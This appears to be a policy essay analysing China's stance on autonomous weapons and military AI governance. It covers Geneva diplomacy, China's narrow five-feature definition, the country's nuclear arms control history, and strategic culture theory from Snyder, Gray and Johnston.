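Days before its announcement, China had submitted another position paper, which Kania found did not repeat the 2016 support for a binding protocol. This 2018 paper defined lethal autonomous weapons by five features, so anything without them was outside the discussion. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) used the same features to define only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which states could ban, and put other systems in an "acceptable" class for states to regulate.

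The proposed ban applies only to weapons with "all of the five characteristics". This excludes a lot, including some loitering munitions, which are armed drones that circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it. For example, a soldier might launch one to attack air-defence radars. The drone would select and attack a radar without human approval, but the ban would not cover it because the soldier could call it off by radio.

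| Feature in China's definition | Does the drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: a payload big enough to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | No, because the soldier can intervene |
| No way to stop it once it has started | No, because the soldier can abort the attack |
| Indiscriminate killing, whatever the conditions or targets | No, because it looks only for radars |
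| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software does not change in flight |

The drone has only one of the five features, so the ban would not apply to it, even though it selects and attacks a target without further human action. It would also meet China's conditions for an acceptable system, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend it at any time and it complies with the laws of war. Kania pointed out in 2018 that a shutdown mechanism would be enough to exclude a weapon from the Chinese definition.

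If the enemy then jams the radio link, the soldier can no longer stop the drone, so it no longer meets the conditions for an acceptable system. But it doesn't count as unacceptable either, because it still attacks only radars and still does not learn. The same is true of a drone built without an abort option. China's paper does not say what should happen to weapons that belong in neither class. These weapons probably matter most, because radio links fail in battle and armies therefore want drones that can finish an attack alone.

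By contrast, armies would give up very little under the ban. Indiscriminate attacks are already illegal, and few commanders would want a weapon that nobody can stop and that learns new behaviour on its own.

China's position also became more permissive between 2016 and 2022. In 2016 it wrote that autonomous weapons could not make proportionate decisions, but by 2022 it accepted that a highly autonomous system could comply with the rules on distinction and proportionality. Better technology might justify this change, but it does not explain why China, which had argued in 2016 that national reviews were inadequate, now wanted countries to decide on their own measures "based on their own national situation". In its 2022 paper, China did call for self-restraint in research, training for operators and human involvement throughout a weapon's life, but each government would judge its own compliance.

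### What China signed and what it avoided

In December 2021, China widened the subject from autonomous weapons to military AI in general with the foreign ministry's *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). Li Song, China's disarmament ambassador, presented it in Geneva. According to the South China Morning Post, he said that countries, "especially great powers", should show restraint in developing AI weapons, and that China opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority.

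Sun Xiaobo of the foreign ministry repeated the point about superiority at the UN in October 2026. According to China Daily, his four principles for military AI were human control, responsible use, differentiated regulation and inclusive consultation. Differentiated regulation seems to be a new name for the two classes of 2022. In the same speech, Sun accused the United States of pursuing "absolute strategic superiority" with its nuclear alliances, so his appeal for restraint was at least partly a criticism of Washington. Neither he nor Li specified a limit on military AI or a way to verify compliance.

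China's decisions on whether to support specific texts are better evidence of its position than its speeches. Outside the UN, it made these decisions mainly at three intergovernmental summits on the responsible military use of AI, the first of which was held in The Hague in 2023.

| Occasion | What governments had to decide on | China's choice |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | A short, non-binding call for responsible military AI | Endorsed it |
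| General Assembly, December 2023 | A resolution on autonomous weapons that asked for a UN report | Abstained |
| Seoul summit, September 2024 | A more detailed "blueprint for action", also non-binding | Did not endorse it |
| General Assembly committee, November 2025 | A resolution urging states to finish the elements of an agreement on autonomous weapons | Abstained |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | A non-binding declaration that 35 of 85 countries signed | Did not endorse it |
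| Geneva review conference, November 2026 | A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument of unsettled legal status | Did not block it |

At the summits, China endorsed the most general text but not the more detailed ones that followed. It did much the same at the civilian AI summits, where it signed the Bletchley Declaration but not the Seoul ministerial statement. Its preference for the UN could explain this, since the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain, all American allies, set the agenda. But the two General Assembly votes weaken that explanation, because China did not vote in favour even at the UN. The United States also stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, so by 2026 China's refusal no longer distinguished it from the United States.

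In November 2025, 156 states voted for the resolution, while the United States and Russia opposed it. Shortly before the vote, China said in its *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) that it supported negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature" and wanted states to agree first on what they were regulating. Because the Geneva talks run on consensus, any state that disliked the proposed definitions, including China, could prevent those conditions from ever being met.

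China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the Geneva talks later that November, did not mention a binding instrument. It asked for a balance between humanitarian concerns and "legitimate military security needs". The omission may mean little, because much of the paper was about clearing landmines. Still, the paper gave no new reason for confidence to campaigners who were counting on Chinese support for a treaty.

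### The night in Geneva

The group of government experts in Geneva adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work, according to the United Nations. By then, 76 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, including 70 members of the convention, a majority of its membership. This count comes from *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which monitors what states say about autonomous weapons.

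It also counted how often countries spoke at the group's session in March. Russia spoke most, and China was not among the 26 countries that made at least five contributions. China was evidently not leading a push for the treaty it said it wanted, though a country can influence a text without speaking much in formal sessions.

The review conference ran from 16 November into the early hours of Saturday the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how delegates weakened the text. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had proposed alternatives to all the important words, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia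 objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and left open whether it would be binding.

Løvold blames Russia and the United States for weakening the text, as does Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Neither includes China. Some of the bargaining was private, so China may have done more than observers saw, but it had little need to. Because two other powers objected, China could keep its reputation as a supporter of a ban and still get an outcome that did not restrict its weapons programmes. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports a campaigner's estimate that only about a dozen states oppose a binding treaty, including the United States, Israel and Russia. China is not on that list, although it accepts no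 more legal limits than those states do.

China's support for a treaty would face a harder test if the majority of states moved the talks out of Geneva, as Løvold thinks they must. They could then adopt a broader definition of autonomous weapons without the consent of Russia or the United States. China, which calls the Geneva convention "the most appropriate forum" for the subject, would have to decide whether to join talks in which it had no veto.

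### The 2025 white paper and the Xiangshan Forum

The most authoritative recent text is the arms control white paper that the State Council's information office published on 27 November 2025. According to AI Safety in China, the government wrote that weapon systems must stay under human control and that military AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". It asked for quality control and ways of responding to risks, promised to avoid an AI arms race, and wanted countries to reduce the risk of AI proliferation. This last aim is in tension with the government's demand elsewhere that all states have equal access to AI.

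In the white paper, the government described the risks from combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses as "increasingly prominent". According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first policy document from the central government to single out that danger. The sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues did not mention risks from AI. The newsletter suggests that the government simply wanted to publicize a workshop on AI and chemicals that China had just hosted with the international chemical weapons inspectorate.

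By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, according to the part of the white paper that China Daily reproduced. Beijing cites these figures with pride. It can therefore accept foreign inspectors in its factories when a treaty requires them and other major powers accept the same. It has proposed nothing similar for military AI, although software would be much harder to inspect than a chemical plant because an army could hide or change it within minutes.

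Like China's diplomats, its defence ministry has endorsed the principle of human control. In March 2026, the ministry's spokesman Jiang Bin said that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control to avoid a technological "runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). He was answering a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so he could easily sound responsible without having to say anything about Chinese weapons.

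About 2,000 officers, diplomats and academics attended the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, China's main defence conference, in mid-September 2026. Most of the reported warnings about AI came from foreigners. Pakistan's defence secretary, Muhammad Ali, said that AI speeds up decisions while disinformation can destroy public trust before governments respond, and the vice-president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked states to preserve human control over force. *AI military risks spark concern at China security conference* (Chu, 2026) also reports concern among delegates from Bangladesh, Malaysia and Laos, but quotes no Chinese official on the subject.

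Francesca Giovannini of Harvard, an American participant in the Xiangshan Forum, argued that governments should regulate how countries behave instead of the technology itself, because they can count warheads but not AI. Chinese state media reported her case for this "behavioral arms control" (Xu, 2026, *Harvard expert on behavioral arms control, China-US ties at Xiangshan Forum*). The idea has merit, because limits that no one can check are of little use. It also suits Beijing, whose 2018 proposal would have restricted how armies used autonomous weapons but not which ones they could build.

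Retired officers can be more direct than serving ones. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reports that the former PLA colonel Zhou Bo, speaking at Tsinghua University that summer, said China and the United States should lead the rule-making for military AI rather than wait for Europe. This conflicts with the official demand that all countries have an equal say. At the same event, Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, called a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He suggested that Beijing and Washington discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. China has not taken up the suggestion in public. The leaders' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons and the one that American officials reported in November 2026 both concern who makes decisions rather than the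 technical capabilities of machines.

### What military authors hope for and fear

China's officers and defence engineers write about AI very differently from its diplomats. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study from Lancaster University, examined all 140 articles in China's largest academic database that were published between 1988 and 2022 and had both "intelligent" and "military" in the title. Most of the authors belonged to military institutes, universities or defence companies. The researchers read every article, more than 800,000 characters in total, and used software to count words.

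The authors overwhelmingly wanted China to move faster. They expected AI to transform war and thought the Chinese armed forces were behind, in some cases behind Israel and Russia as well as the United States. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other foreign countries combined. Interest had been slight until 2015. It grew rapidly after the Pentagon announced a strategy of using new technology to stay ahead of its rivals, and after Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016.

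Many of the hopes concerned command. The most cited and downloaded article in the sample was about AlphaGo. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University and his co-authors thought the same methods could transform military decision-making. In another article, Hu wrote that AI differed from earlier kinds of modernisation. A country that was late to mechanise its army could buy better equipment, but one that fell behind in AI might never recover, he wrote, "because war may not give you time to catch up".

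Warnings were rare. Li Hao and Du Yanbo criticised colleagues who built military theories on a vague idea of AI and a lot of imagination. They feared that hasty adoption would bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" and set back military reform. They worried that AI might make the PLA worse at fighting, rather than that it might endanger civilians or make wars easier to start, the risks Chinese diplomats had stressed in 2016.

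The search method probably exaggerates the enthusiasm. People who put "intelligent" and "military" in a title tend to promote the idea, and the search would miss a lawyer's paper on "autonomous" or "unmanned" weapons. The sample also stops in 2022, before Chinese officers had seen much of the drone war in Ukraine or any of the recent AI agents. Censorship probably kept some doubts out of the sample as well.

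Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (CSET, 2024) looked specifically for doubts about the PLA's ability to use AI, and found more of them. It draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, which raise concerns about a lack of good military data, networks that an enemy could disrupt, and systems that commanders could not trust. These concerns are compatible with the urgency in the Lancaster sample, since an engineer who thinks Chinese systems are brittle has a reason to ask for more money to improve them.

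The fear of losing command may restrain the PLA more than any of the diplomatic texts. Kania thought the PLA was unlikely to use fully autonomous weapons, because it centralises control and is reluctant to give even its own officers much independence. It is also the Communist Party's army, and the party has little reason to want weapons it cannot be sure of controlling. She did expect Chinese commanders to be fairly comfortable with a person supervising a weapon rather than approving each attack. The preference for control may not last in a war, though, because a commander who is losing radio contact with drones may have to let them act autonomously or lose the use of them.

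### Is the ambiguity deliberate?

Kania suspects that China's support for a ban may be a form of "legal warfare", a part of Chinese military doctrine that treats law as a means of restricting an opponent and winning the argument over who is in the right. China could support a ban in words to put pressure on democratic governments, whose voters care about killer robots, while keeping its own options open. She also found that the PLA's 2011 dictionary defined an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that automatically pursues, distinguishes and destroys enemy targets. The radar-hunting drone easily fits that definition. China's armed forces had this broad, workable definition years before its diplomats in Geneva proposed a narrow one.

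Other major powers' positions are arguably no clearer than China's. American policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force without defining what level is appropriate. For years, Britain defined an autonomous system as one that could understand a commander's higher-level intent, which no weapon could do. Mako, who is critical of China, acknowledges that other powers also reveal little about the autonomous weapons they are building or how they review them. The United States and Russia have gone further than China in opposing binding rules.

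The reply shows that China is not unusual, but a common practice can still be deliberate. It also obscures a difference between the American and Chinese wording. "Appropriate" human judgement is vague and could be strict or lax, depending on who applies it. China's five features are fairly precise, and applying them to a real weapon shows how little they would prohibit. China's position is instead vague about what counts as human control and when conditions will be "mature".

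In 2022 China invited states to work out more specific criteria for autonomy and evolution. But according to Mako, its contributions through 2025 still required a weapon to have all five features, and it had offered no new working papers by early 2026. During those years, drones that could find targets by themselves went from prototypes to the battlefield. This suggests that the newness of the technology was not China's only reason for adopting the narrow definition.

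China may have arrived at this position without anyone in Beijing planning it. The foreign ministry handles the Geneva talks, while the PLA decides what weapons it needs. A diplomat who wanted a broader ban would have to persuade the PLA to give something up, but can repeat the existing text without that fight. Outsiders cannot tell whether the position reflects a strategy or this kind of stalemate, because China would submit the same papers in either case. Either way, foreign negotiators should ask China about particular weapons, starting with a drone that has lost its radio link, and try to have someone from the PLA present to answer.

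## What did China take from nuclear arms control?

Chinese nuclear experts commonly describe arms control as a way for stronger countries to hold China back. China faced nuclear threats in the 1950s and 1960s, built its own bomb, rejected the main treaties and joined them only in the 1990s. Its officials still defend the principles they drew from those years, although China now has about 600 warheads. They have also begun to apply these principles to AI, although several of them don't fit it well.

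### From American threats to the test ban

Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University, a former missile designer, begins his account in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) with American nuclear threats during the Korean War. He writes that Chinese leaders decided in January 1955 to build nuclear weapons. China faced more American threats in two crises over Taiwan in the 1950s, and Soviet threats during a border conflict in 1969.

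In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests except those underground. China had not yet tested a bomb, and Wu says the three tried to bring it into the treaty to keep it from ever testing one. Americans who have studied the period largely agree. Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, says that preventing a Chinese bomb was one of the earliest aims of arms control between the superpowers, and that the Kennedy administration considered military action against China's nuclear programme.

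China tested its first bomb in October 1964. It justified the test as a response to American "nuclear blackmail" and promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons, under any circumstances. China gave up little by promising this at the time, since a country with hardly any bombs would have been reckless to use one first against the United States. But it has kept the policy ever since.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries, including China, keep nuclear weapons and barred everyone else from getting them. China refused to sign because it thought the treaty discriminated against developing countries. It joined in 1992. By then, Gallagher explains, the superpowers had renounced efforts to gain military superiority, scrapped their intermediate-range missiles and agreed to large cuts in long-range weapons. China's nuclear industry also wanted American technology, and Washington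 would not fully carry out a cooperation agreement unless China joined the treaty.

Signing the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 was a bigger sacrifice. China had joined treaties on outer space, Antarctica and the seabed, but none of them really limited its arsenal. *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (Gill and Medeiros, 2000) describes the test ban as the first multilateral agreement in which China capped its own weapons capabilities under verifiable conditions. China finished a planned series of tests before signing. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

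### Principles for the weaker side

China's oldest arms control principle is that the countries with the most weapons should cut first. In 1982 it offered to join later reductions if the superpowers halved their arsenals and stopped testing, improving and producing nuclear weapons. By 1988 it had replaced the 50% figure with a demand for "drastic" cuts, and in 2000 Gill and Medeiros thought it might also add conditions on the quality of weapons. The United States and Russia have since cut far more than half of their 1982 arsenals, but China has not joined the reductions. American critics can fairly say that the conditions keep changing, but neither country stopped improving its weapons, as the 1982 offer required.

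Chinese experts also care more about what another country intends than about how many weapons it has. Gallagher found that they mainly want to know whether the United States sees China as an enemy or a partner, and that they take promises such as no first use seriously. American officials long dismissed these promises as propaganda because a government could break one overnight. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in University of Technology Sydney (2025), thinks Beijing also has a practical reason to promote no first use. He says it wants the United States to accept mutual vulnerability, meaning that neither country could escape retaliation.

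Inspections worry Chinese officials because the stronger side may learn more from them. During the test-ban talks, China accepted remote monitoring and on-site inspections, but it wanted strict rules on when inspectors could come because it feared that powerful countries would use the visits to spy. It also wanted the international monitoring system to include satellites. The United States, which had its own satellites, thought this was a waste of money. China was therefore willing to be monitored, and later accepted hundreds of chemical weapons inspections, but it objected to arrangements that left it dependent on other countries' intelligence.

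Chinese experts also learned from the test ban that a rule applied equally to all countries can preserve the gaps between them. By Wu's count, the United States had conducted 1,050 tests and China 45. The treaty stopped both countries from testing, but Wu thinks it left China stuck at a low technical level, especially in designing new warheads and ensuring that old ones would work. *Implications of a Comprehensive Test Ban for China's Security Policy*, a paper from Stanford's security research centre, compared the five nuclear powers' programmes and likewise concluded that the ban would constrain China's most.

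Li Bin, a physicist who joined China's test-ban delegation in 1996, traces some of these differences to how each country thinks about security. In his introduction to Li and Zhao (2016), *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking*, he says American analysts look for enemies with the ability and intention to do harm, whereas Chinese analysts look for dangerous situations, which may have domestic causes. They particularly worry about "technical lagging", when another country masters a military technology that China has not. China may then develop the technology to understand it, without necessarily deploying it. A foreign intelligence agency would have trouble telling this kind of research from preparation for war.

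### What openness costs a small arsenal

A numerical example illustrates the Chinese case for secrecy. Suppose a small nuclear power hides 20 missiles among 200 sites, and a large one hides 1,000 missiles among 10,000 sites. Each faces an attacker with 100 warheads, and every warhead destroys whatever is at the site it hits.

| What the attacker knows | Small arsenal: missiles left | Large arsenal: missiles left |
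|---|---|---|
| Only the list of possible sites | 10 on average | 990 on average |
| Where every missile is | 0 | 900 |

Openness causes the large power to lose more missiles than the small one, 90 compared with 10, but the large power can still retaliate with 900, while the small power has no deterrent left.

Revealing only the total number of missiles can hurt the small power as well. An attacker who has found 18 missiles and knows there are 20 might trust missile defences to stop the other two. If the attacker didn't know the total and it could be 60, they would have to expect up to 42 in reply.

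Secrecy also carries a risk, because a rival who cannot see an arsenal may prepare for the largest one it can imagine. Commercial satellites have photographed about 320 new missile silos in China, and Wu reports that American strategists are discussing more warheads to target them. The example also suggests that China should need less secrecy as its arsenal grows. Wu answers that Chinese experts still doubt their missiles would survive a future attack, since American precision weapons and missile defences are improving too.

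### Learning or adaptation?

In a 1996 article, the Harvard political scientist Iain Johnston asked whether China's turn towards arms control in the 1980s and 1990s was learning or adaptation. Learning would mean Chinese leaders had changed their basic beliefs, for example by concluding that an arms race makes everyone less safe. Adaptation would mean they had kept their beliefs and changed their tactics because the old ones had become too damaging to China. A change that was only adaptation is less likely to last, because leaders may change course again if the old tactics become less damaging.

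Johnston leaned towards adaptation. China had trained more specialists and its diplomats had become more active, but he saw little sign that its leaders had given up a power-political view of security. In related work, he described Chinese military writers who wanted a force able to fight a limited nuclear war. Gallagher thinks such writers wanted to be able to hit military targets to show resolve and deter further attacks, rather than to win a nuclear war.

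Johnston later gave more weight to social contact. For *Social States*, he studied how Chinese diplomats behaved in four settings between 1980 and 2000, including the test-ban talks and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where governments now discuss autonomous weapons. The diplomats copied how others worked, cared what others thought of them and were sometimes persuaded by them. Johnston concluded that this contact made China more willing to accept limits on itself. Only persuasion counts as learning in his earlier sense, though, because a government can copy others or protect its reputation without changing its mind.

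The test ban is the best case for comparing these explanations, because China gave something up by signing. China's weapons scientists and officers had deep reservations about signing, as Gill and Medeiros report. But after France's last test in January 1996, China was the only country still testing. Japan had suspended grant aid in protest, and three Central Asian neighbours had complained about possible environmental damage. When China announced its own moratorium that July, it said it was responding partly to appeals from countries without nuclear weapons. After China signed, Japan opened talks on a new loan package of about $5.3 billion. Concern for reputation and money explains this decision well enough without any change in China's beliefs about nuclear war.

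Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, makes a stronger claim for outside pressure, although he studied China's exports rather than its own arsenal. He argues that American policy did the most to change those exports between 1980 and 2001. The United States offered access to civilian nuclear technology and satellite launches, and imposed sanctions six times over weapons-related exports. By the early 2000s, China exported few nuclear goods, but its companies were still helping missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran. Medeiros also found that Chinese officials had come to see some of their promises as political commitments that depended on good relations with the United States. American plans for missile defence, for example, made them less willing to support non-proliferation.

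Gallagher argues that China made concessions when its leaders believed the other nuclear powers were moving towards Chinese ideas, not because Chinese officials had learned to think like Americans. Her account fits China's decision to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which followed years of superpower cuts. It explains less about the test ban, where the pressure on Beijing is well documented.

Adaptation best fits the government's record, but some Chinese experts seem to have learned. Wu's Chinese-language *Arms Control and Global Strategic Stability in Great Power Competition* argued that the US-Soviet negotiations showed the value of regular talks and openness about new weapons. In 2025 he called on China to go through "nuclear learning" and accept that rivals share an interest in avoiding war, which suggests he thinks the leadership has not yet done so.

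### More warheads, the same positions

China's stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, according to Wu. American estimates for the earlier years are lower but also show rapid growth. *Chinese Nuclear Policy* (Zhao 2024) cites a Pentagon projection of 1,500 warheads by 2035. Zhao also notes that officials used to call the force "lean and effective", but in 2021 began to speak of a "high-level" strategic deterrent. China may also be preparing to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land.

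Analysts disagree about why China is building up its nuclear arsenal. The American Spectator's *The Arms Controllers Are Back* reports that Fravel, Hiim and Trøan think China is reacting to changes in American nuclear strategy and might slow down if Washington showed restraint. The article rejects their advice. Zhao has explored the possibility that the build-up serves political aims. APLN's *What Are China's Nuclear Weapons For?* suggests that Washington might have a better chance of influencing the build-up if it does.

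China's larger arsenal has not made it more eager to negotiate. In 2020 the Trump administration wanted China to join its arms talks with Russia, and American officials publicised a photograph of Chinese flags beside empty seats in Vienna. Zhao (2020) correctly saw "no chance" that Beijing would change its long-held views within the year. He also expected China's growing influence to create pressure on it to take part in arms control. Beijing held one round of official consultations with the United States, in November 2023, but suspended them in July 2024 and blamed American arms sales to Taiwan.

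This fit another Chinese position, that nuclear issues are part of the wider relationship between the two countries, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* explains. China had also cut off military contacts in 1999, after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade. American negotiators usually want to keep talks on the gravest dangers separate from other disputes. The new AI dialogue faces the same problem.

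Distrust has grown since the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. Days later, the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in 2020. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* asks what Washington hoped to gain from the timing. On-site inspections under the test-ban treaty could help settle such a dispute, but they cannot take place until the treaty enters into force, which requires both countries to ratify it.

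In July 2026 a Chinese submarine test-fired a long-range missile into the Pacific. CGTN's *China urges relevant countries to stop abusing multilateral arms control mechanisms* (2026) reports that the United States and other countries issued a joint statement in Geneva the following month, saying that recent testing in the Pacific had not followed "standard practices" for advance notice. They wanted the countries concerned to follow the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement under which members announce their launches.

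China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, replied that China had never joined the code but had still notified the United States and others as a gesture of goodwill (Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against 'political manipulation'* (2026)). He added that China had conducted only three intercontinental missile tests, the fewest of the five recognised nuclear powers. That count presumably excludes tests over China's own territory.

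China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009, so it does not object to notification duties in principle. With the United States, it prefers to decide case by case what to announce. That leaves it free to withhold notice when relations are bad, which is when a surprise launch would be most dangerous.

### Who applies these lessons to AI?

Diplomats and AI scholars have done most of the work of bringing nuclear ideas into AI governance, while nuclear specialists such as Li and Wu have played little visible part. One reason is that the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control also coordinates China's AI diplomacy, so its officials already know the vocabulary of arms control. The department's director, Sun Xiaobo, told a UN meeting in October 2026 that the peaceful use of science and technology is an "inalienable right" of all countries, according to China Daily.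 The Non-Proliferation Treaty uses the same phrase for the right to nuclear energy. In both cases, developing countries want a promise of access in return for accepting limits.

China's 2018 proposal to ban only the use of autonomous weapons also follows its approach to nuclear arms control. Li and Zhao explain that Chinese experts see limits on use as the best first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons. However, China has not proposed abolition as a later step for AI weapons.

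Some AI scholars draw a more hopeful lesson from nuclear history and, like Wu, treat its agreements as models. The World Internet Conference plan borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which China joined in 1984, and Sun Chenghao wants to build on the 2024 nuclear promise.

The military scholar Hu Xiaofeng's warning about falling behind in AI reflects the fear of technical lagging that Li described. Gallagher adds a diplomatic motive for keeping up, since China wants to be included when other countries discuss how to use a new technology.

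China's position on reporting AI incidents is the reverse of its position on giving notice of missile tests. According to 玉渊谭天, China wants the AI incident channel to have deadlines and consequences for not reporting, but it insists that notice of missile tests is voluntary. The simplest explanation is that Beijing expects the most serious AI incidents to involve American models, so a duty to report would mostly bind Washington. If so, China could lose interest in strict reporting once its own models are equally capable.

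### Where the comparison breaks

Governments own nuclear weapons, but companies build the most advanced AI. A Chinese negotiator who promised to limit AI would be committing DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which earn money from the technology. Beijing can put far more pressure on these companies than Washington can on American ones, and it has already made some of them register before releasing models abroad. But the test ban took years to negotiate even though only a handful of state laboratories had to stop work. An AI agreement would affect many more developers, whose products change every few months.

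Software also undermines the principle that the strongest should cut first. Replacing a dismantled warhead takes time and nuclear material, but a company that deletes a model may have copies elsewhere, and nobody can recall an open-weight model. The pressure that reduced China's nuclear exports worked on sales that governments could trace and stop. The nearest equivalent to those goods in AI is advanced chips, which inspectors can at least count. China is badly behind in chips, so a system based on counting them would revive its old fears about inspection.

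The case for secrecy is also different for AI. In the missile example, openness lets an attacker destroy the small arsenal by revealing where to aim, but publishing a model does not help anyone destroy it. A government would still have reasons to hide military AI, since an enemy who knew its weaknesses could exploit them. But secrecy does not protect a country from a system that escapes its own developers, and the country may then need help from a rival that has already seen the same fault. Chinese security thinking, as Li describes it, pays attention to dangers that arise at home, so it can take account of this problem more easily than a search for foreign enemies would.

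China is closer to the United States in AI models than it was in nuclear weapons. When China tested its first bomb, the United States had tens of thousands, but the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. A freeze on model capabilities would therefore hold China back much less than the nuclear test ban did. China might still refuse a freeze, because it is close enough to have a real chance of catching up. The gap in computing power is far wider, by McGuire's estimate, so a limit on the chips each country may add would look to Beijing much like the test ban, which came when China had carried out 45 tests and the United States 1,050.

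## What is strategic culture, and has it explained Chinese conduct before?

China's dislike of rules that preserve its disadvantages may come from its position as the weaker side, or from older beliefs about conflict that would persist even if China became stronger. The theory of strategic culture emphasizes these lasting beliefs. Scholars have mostly used it to explain China's wars, with mixed success. The most careful study found the same hard-line reasoning in China over many centuries, but relative power predicts most of the same wars. Scholars also disagree about whether the culture is warlike, peaceful or both.

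### Can a culture explain its own behaviour?

The term "strategic culture" comes from Jack Snyder's *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977), a RAND Corporation study of Soviet nuclear thinking. American planners hoped that a nuclear war could stay limited if each side held back in its choice of targets and weapons. Snyder argued that this idea conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not show the restraint that Americans expected. He cautioned that the evidence on Soviet doctrine was ambiguous, that even deep beliefs could slowly change, and that the pressures of a crisis might affect decisions regardless of doctrine.

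Other scholars made broader claims. *Strategic culture as context* (Gray, 1999) defined culture to include a country's habits of behaviour as well as its ideas. Gray thought nobody could act outside their culture. "Germans cannot help but be Germans", he wrote, even in a war they would rather have fought differently.

If culture includes behaviour, it is hard to use culture to explain behaviour. For example, an analyst could say that China abstained in the 2025 UN vote on autonomous weapons because its strategic culture is averse to binding limits, and cite China's record of abstaining as evidence of that culture. This only restates what it is meant to explain. Scobell (2005), in *Strategic Culture and China*, sums up this kind of reasoning as "Chinese act like this because this is how Chinese act." If China had voted in favour, the same analyst could have said that Chinese culture values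 harmony.

Gray admitted that his early work had been careless about causes and perhaps circular. But he denied that anyone could separate ideas from behaviour, because the people who act have already absorbed the culture. He saw culture as the context that gives an action its meaning, and thought scholars should interpret behaviour rather than predict it. His example was Britain, a naval power that sent a huge army to the continent in the First World War. He wrote that British culture explained why this role felt so different for Britain than for other great powers, but not why Britain took it on. In a later paper, reprinted in *From the Archives* (2026), he said that whether the definition of strategic culture should include behaviour mattered only to people who build theories.

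Gray's approach may be good enough for an officer trying to understand an opponent. But it doesn't help anyone decide whether culture or relative power better explains China's conduct, because that requires a definition under which culture could turn out to have had no effect.

### Johnston's reading of the military classics

Iain Johnston proposed such a definition in *Cultural Realism* (1995), before his work on China's arms control diplomats. He explained the method again and extended it to Mao Zedong in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security* (Katzenstein, 1996).

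Johnston defines a strategic culture as a ranking of options that follows from people's beliefs about whether war is a normal part of human affairs, whether every gain for the enemy is a loss for oneself, and whether force works. If the ranking differed from text to text or changed over time, Johnston would conclude that the country had no single strategic culture.

He looked for the ranking in the Seven Military Classics, a collection that includes Sunzi's *Art of War* and was studied by candidates for China's military examinations from the eleventh century. In each text he traced the claims about cause and effect to see which actions the writer thought would make the state secure. He also studied the idioms and key words. He found two rankings.

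| | Hard-line strand ("parabellum") | Confucian strand |
|---|---|---|
| War | Always a danger | Inauspicious, for unavoidable cases only |
| The enemy | A threat to destroy | Someone good government can win over |
| Order of preference | Attack, then static defence, then accommodation | Accommodation, then defence, then attack |

"Parabellum" comes from the Latin saying "If you want peace, prepare for war." The hard-line strand is flexible about timing, holding that a state should attack when strong and, when weak, defend itself or make peace until the balance changes.

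Johnston concluded that the Confucian strand was mainly an ideal. With one exception, the classics contained little about how to apply it. Several placed it in a legendary age of wise kings, and they rarely connected it to defeating an enemy. *Relational Strategic Culture, Strategy-Making, and China*, published by The Strategy Bridge, quotes Johnston as saying that the classics treat diplomacy as a prelude to violence, a way to consolidate the gains of war, or part of an ideal with little bearing on their main advice.

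Johnston then tested whether these ideas had affected policy under the Ming dynasty (1368–1644), which is known for building walls against Mongol raids from the north. He analysed officials' memorials about the Mongols with the same method he had used on the classics, and compared them with what the dynasty did. The officials' reasoning was mostly hard-line, and they described peace treaties and static defences as temporary measures. The Ming also tended to attack more when they were stronger. Johnston inferred that the hard-line strand guided decisions, while rulers used Confucian language mainly to justify them.

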